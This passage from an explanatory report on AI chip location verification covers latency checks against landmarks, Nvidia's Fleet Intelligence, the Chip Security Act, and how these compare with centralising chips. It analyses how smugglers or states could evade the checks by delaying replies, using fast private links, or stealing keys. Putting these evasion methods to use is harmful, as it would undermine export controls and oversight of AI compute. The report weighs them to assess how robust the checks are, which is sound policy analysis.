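4. The landmark converts the time the reply took into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. The measured time includes the time the chip spends signing, so a nearby chip that takes a millisecond to sign could appear to be up to 100 km away.

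*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, works through an example with a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo whose signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way must be within 933 km of the landmark, which makes a location in China implausible. If a smuggler has taken the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km, so the regulator can't rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

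Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, far less than the second limit, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and congestion slows it further. In IAPS's data, a signal from Seoul took about as long to reach Shanghai as to reach Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. Combining the limits from several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. The best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles, according to an estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

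Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

The checks would be cheap. IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest figure is less than a dollar a year per H100-equivalent worldwide.

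### What a reply can't show

A quick reply shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Neither reply shows which building the chip is in, which customer is using it or what program it is running.

Chips that are switched off can't reply. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method wouldn't detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, because most known smuggling seems to happen before chips reach a working data centre.

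A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring sellers to register each chip's destination, and each chip to send a signed reply from there within 60 days of delivery. A missing reply would be a warning. Replies from the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China would have been overdue within two months, and the replicas in its warehouse couldn't have signed any. The company could still have said that it was waiting for power or space, so someone would have had to visit to check.

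Location checks are much less useful for finding chips that smugglers already have. Older chips would need new firmware (the built-in software that controls them), and their owners in China have no reason to install it.

### Slow replies, fast links and stolen keys

An operator can easily delay a chip's replies, which makes the chip seem farther away and its location less certain. In one experiment that IAPS cites, researchers shifted a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A fixed time limit on replies counters this tactic. If a chip registered in Tokyo had to answer a server in Osaka within five milliseconds, a late reply would fail the check.

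Speeding up replies is harder but more useful to a cheat. A private fibre line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a distant chip could meet a time limit set to allow for those delays. IAPS estimates that a private line from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Anyone with thousands of smuggled chips could afford that.

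Radio and laser signals travel even faster through air or space, at up to 300 km per millisecond. Over such a link, a chip 1,000 km away could reply in about 6.7 milliseconds and appear to be within 670 km. A regulator could prevent this by basing its limits on the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS thinks more than half of correctly located chips might then fail the check.

A smuggler who has stolen a chip's key can fake the chip's location without manipulating the timing. The smuggler could put the key in a small computer in Singapore, near the landmark, and run the chip in Shenzhen. The computer would sign each random number correctly and promptly, so the landmark would detect nothing wrong. Without the key, the smuggler would have to relay each number to Shenzhen and back, which would add a detectable delay.

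How well the checks work therefore depends on how hard the keys are to extract. Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where removing it would take highly specialised tools, according to a hardware security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to repeat the work 10,000 times. A software flaw that exposed the keys would make the attack much easier.

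IAPS concludes that delay-based checks would probably deter companies that fear getting caught, but that a determined state could evade them. That seems right for today's chips.

### Enclosures and secure processors

Better physical protection would make keys harder to steal. A tamper-evident enclosure surrounds a chip or server and records any attempt to open it. It might contain a mesh of fine wires, so that cutting through the case breaks a circuit and erases the key.

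An add-on secure processor is a small computer that sits beside the AI chip and follows the regulator's rules as well as the operator's commands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that would protect the identity key. It could also measure its distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area, keeping its exact location private. Scher and Thiergart point out that a sufficiently strong version would make location verification unnecessary, because a regulator could enforce rules on the chip wherever it was.

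Existing chips are harder to protect. H100s appear to have a safeguard against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure enough and think new chips may be needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the option of enclosing the whole server, which avoids altering the chip. But technicians would have to check the chips before sealing them in, cooling and cables would have to pass through the case, and each repair would break the seal.

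*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests sensors outside the chips. These could measure power use and show whether an operator's declared work accounts for it. They would be easier to add to existing data centres, but inspectors would have to stop the operator from tampering with them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing thousands of small security blocks built into each new chip. The chip would stop working unless it regularly received fresh authorisation, and removing one block would leave all the others in place. The blocks could not be added to finished chips, and new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already in use.

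### How long robust versions would take

MIRI prefers centralisation largely because mechanisms for monitoring chips where they stand would take time to develop. Its treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website cite estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) for mechanisms that could withstand a competent state trying to avoid detection. Robust versions would take two to five years to develop, while weaker but possibly workable ones would take months.

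MIRI knew of no significant progress when it wrote the notes, more than a year after those estimates, so it counted the full development time from the date of the notes. Aarne and colleagues thought that getting the mechanisms into use through new chips might then take another four years, but MIRI hopes that old chips can be retrofitted in one to two years if governments are already tracking them. If retrofitting began only after development, the whole process would take three to seven years.

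Since then, the weaker versions have advanced much more than the robust ones. Developers have built a rudimentary location check for H100s using rented Google Cloud servers, and Nvidia has released its own software. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that strongly tamper-resistant location hardware still needed research and development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* found that same month that full on-chip governance was not yet available for most hardware.

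Forecasts for the software vary too. Scher and Thiergart estimate that location tracking would take two to four years, whereas Avellar and Grunewald think a regulator could introduce it in about one. Some of the difference may come from how secure each pair expects the system to be.

### Nvidia's software in late 2026

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

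Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each equalled 2.5 H100s, they would make up little more than 1% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or whether it applies to older equipment. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

The requirement could make it harder for a company like Megaspeed to leave its missing chips unexplained. But it covers cloud companies, and a front company might not present itself as one. Nvidia would also need complete sales records to notice that a chip had never appeared in the system, and its records for Megaspeed were 50,000 chips short.

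Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet is checking its own chips in its own data centres, which is much easier than checking those of a customer that may be lying.

### The Chip Security Act

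Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

The Act then became part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text released on 8 December 2026 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg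 report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to location verification. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a chip security mechanism, so the Commerce Department could choose audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that operators could prepare for periodic visits.

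The committee's version also gives Commerce a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two in which it could require them, so they might not be required until about four years after the Act became law. The negotiated text may differ on any of these points.

### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

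The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tool supports his account.

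Trade associations have also asked for proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that nobody can prove this without deploying it. A trial in a few countries with a high risk of smuggling would be a reasonable compromise, since it would show how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail the check.

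Foreign customers may also distrust American chips that report their location and buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei instead. China's government has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Supporters of tracking answer that, if reliable, it could allow the United States to sell chips to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either. A defence ministry would probably care about a location check, while customers who only want computing capacity may care little.

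Privacy advocates compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal from the 1990s for encryption hardware with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The comparison is weak if the system only measures delays, because the delays reveal the chip's rough location and nothing about its data. It is stronger for secure processors that examine what the chip is doing.

Some companies also fear that location checks will lead to a remote off-switch, which hackers or a hostile government might exploit. The bill's draft did not require off-switches and barred features that would weaken cybersecurity, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, so the fear is reasonable, although Congress would have to pass a separate law.

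### Which approach works against whom

The table compares centralisation with the monitoring that existing chips could support.

| Adversary | Centralisation | Monitoring chips where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling network | Little help unless sellers can deliver only to registered sites | Good at flagging chips that never check in; poor at finding those already lost |
| Disloyal employee | Better guards, but each person may reach more chips | Notices when a stolen chip stops answering |
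| Dishonest operator | Inspectors can live on site and test the chips | Detects moved chips, but not forbidden use |
| Host state | Makes secret removal difficult and open seizure easier | Weak, since a state may be able to extract keys |

Monitoring chips in place has its clearest advantage against smuggling networks, because it can cover a chip from the day of delivery without a regulator having to move it. This advantage depends on investigators following up the alarms. If a million chips checked in daily and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day. Two days of false alarms would outnumber the end-use checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security completed in the 2025 fiscal year.

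Guards and location checks address different insider risks. A guard can stop an employee from leaving with a chip, while a location check reveals the theft afterwards, perhaps within hours. An administrator could hide the theft by recording the missing chip as faulty, but only until someone asked to see it.

A dishonest operator is harder to monitor remotely because it controls the building, the network and the staff. It could claim that a broken cable had stopped 1,000 chips from reporting. Inspectors at a large site could go and check the racks, but a regulator relying on remote checks would have to send someone. Both approaches need further checks on what the chips are computing to detect forbidden use.

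Neither is reliable against a host state today. Robust off-switches could change that, because the chips at a seized site would stop working when their authorisation ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that several independent parties might have to approve each renewal. If authorisation lasted a week, a government that seized 100,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10^25 operations before they stopped. That is an eighth of the compute used in the largest training runs of late 2025, but 60 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. To keep a seizure of this size under that limit, authorisation would have to expire in less than three hours, and a network failure could then shut down an honest data centre.

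### Using both

Monitoring devices are easier to fit and check at large sites. Technicians could enclose thousands of servers in one workshop instead of travelling to hundreds of server rooms, and inspectors could watch them work. Location checks would also be more precise at a site with its own landmark. If about 1,000 false alarms a day were spread evenly over five sites, each resident team would have about 200 to check, often by walking down a corridor. With 500 sites, each would have only about two a day, but probably no resident inspector.

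Monitoring devices are most useful where centralisation leaves gaps. A chip can't respond to location checks while it is in a lorry, but a sealed container with its own tracker can show whether someone has diverted or opened it, and the chip's first response to a check confirms its arrival. Location checks could also cover clusters below MIRI's 16-chip limit. But they are accurate only to within 20 miles, too imprecise to tell one building from another, so they couldn't easily show that several such clusters in the same city were working together.

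Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests for small owners. A regulator would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Officials there would check that it was genuine and send it back. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small, although a laboratory with one server would notice it more than a large data centre would.

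Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods in layers. Automatic location checks would run continuously, an unexplained failure would lead to a live video inspection, and officials would visit if doubts remained. An operator might fake the video with AI, so the auditor would ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

A government could rely less on centralisation over time. It could begin by registering all its chips and moving the least secure ones to a central site, then fit enclosures or secure processors while the chips were there. Once these devices had withstood serious attempts to defeat them, owners could take their chips back to their own buildings.
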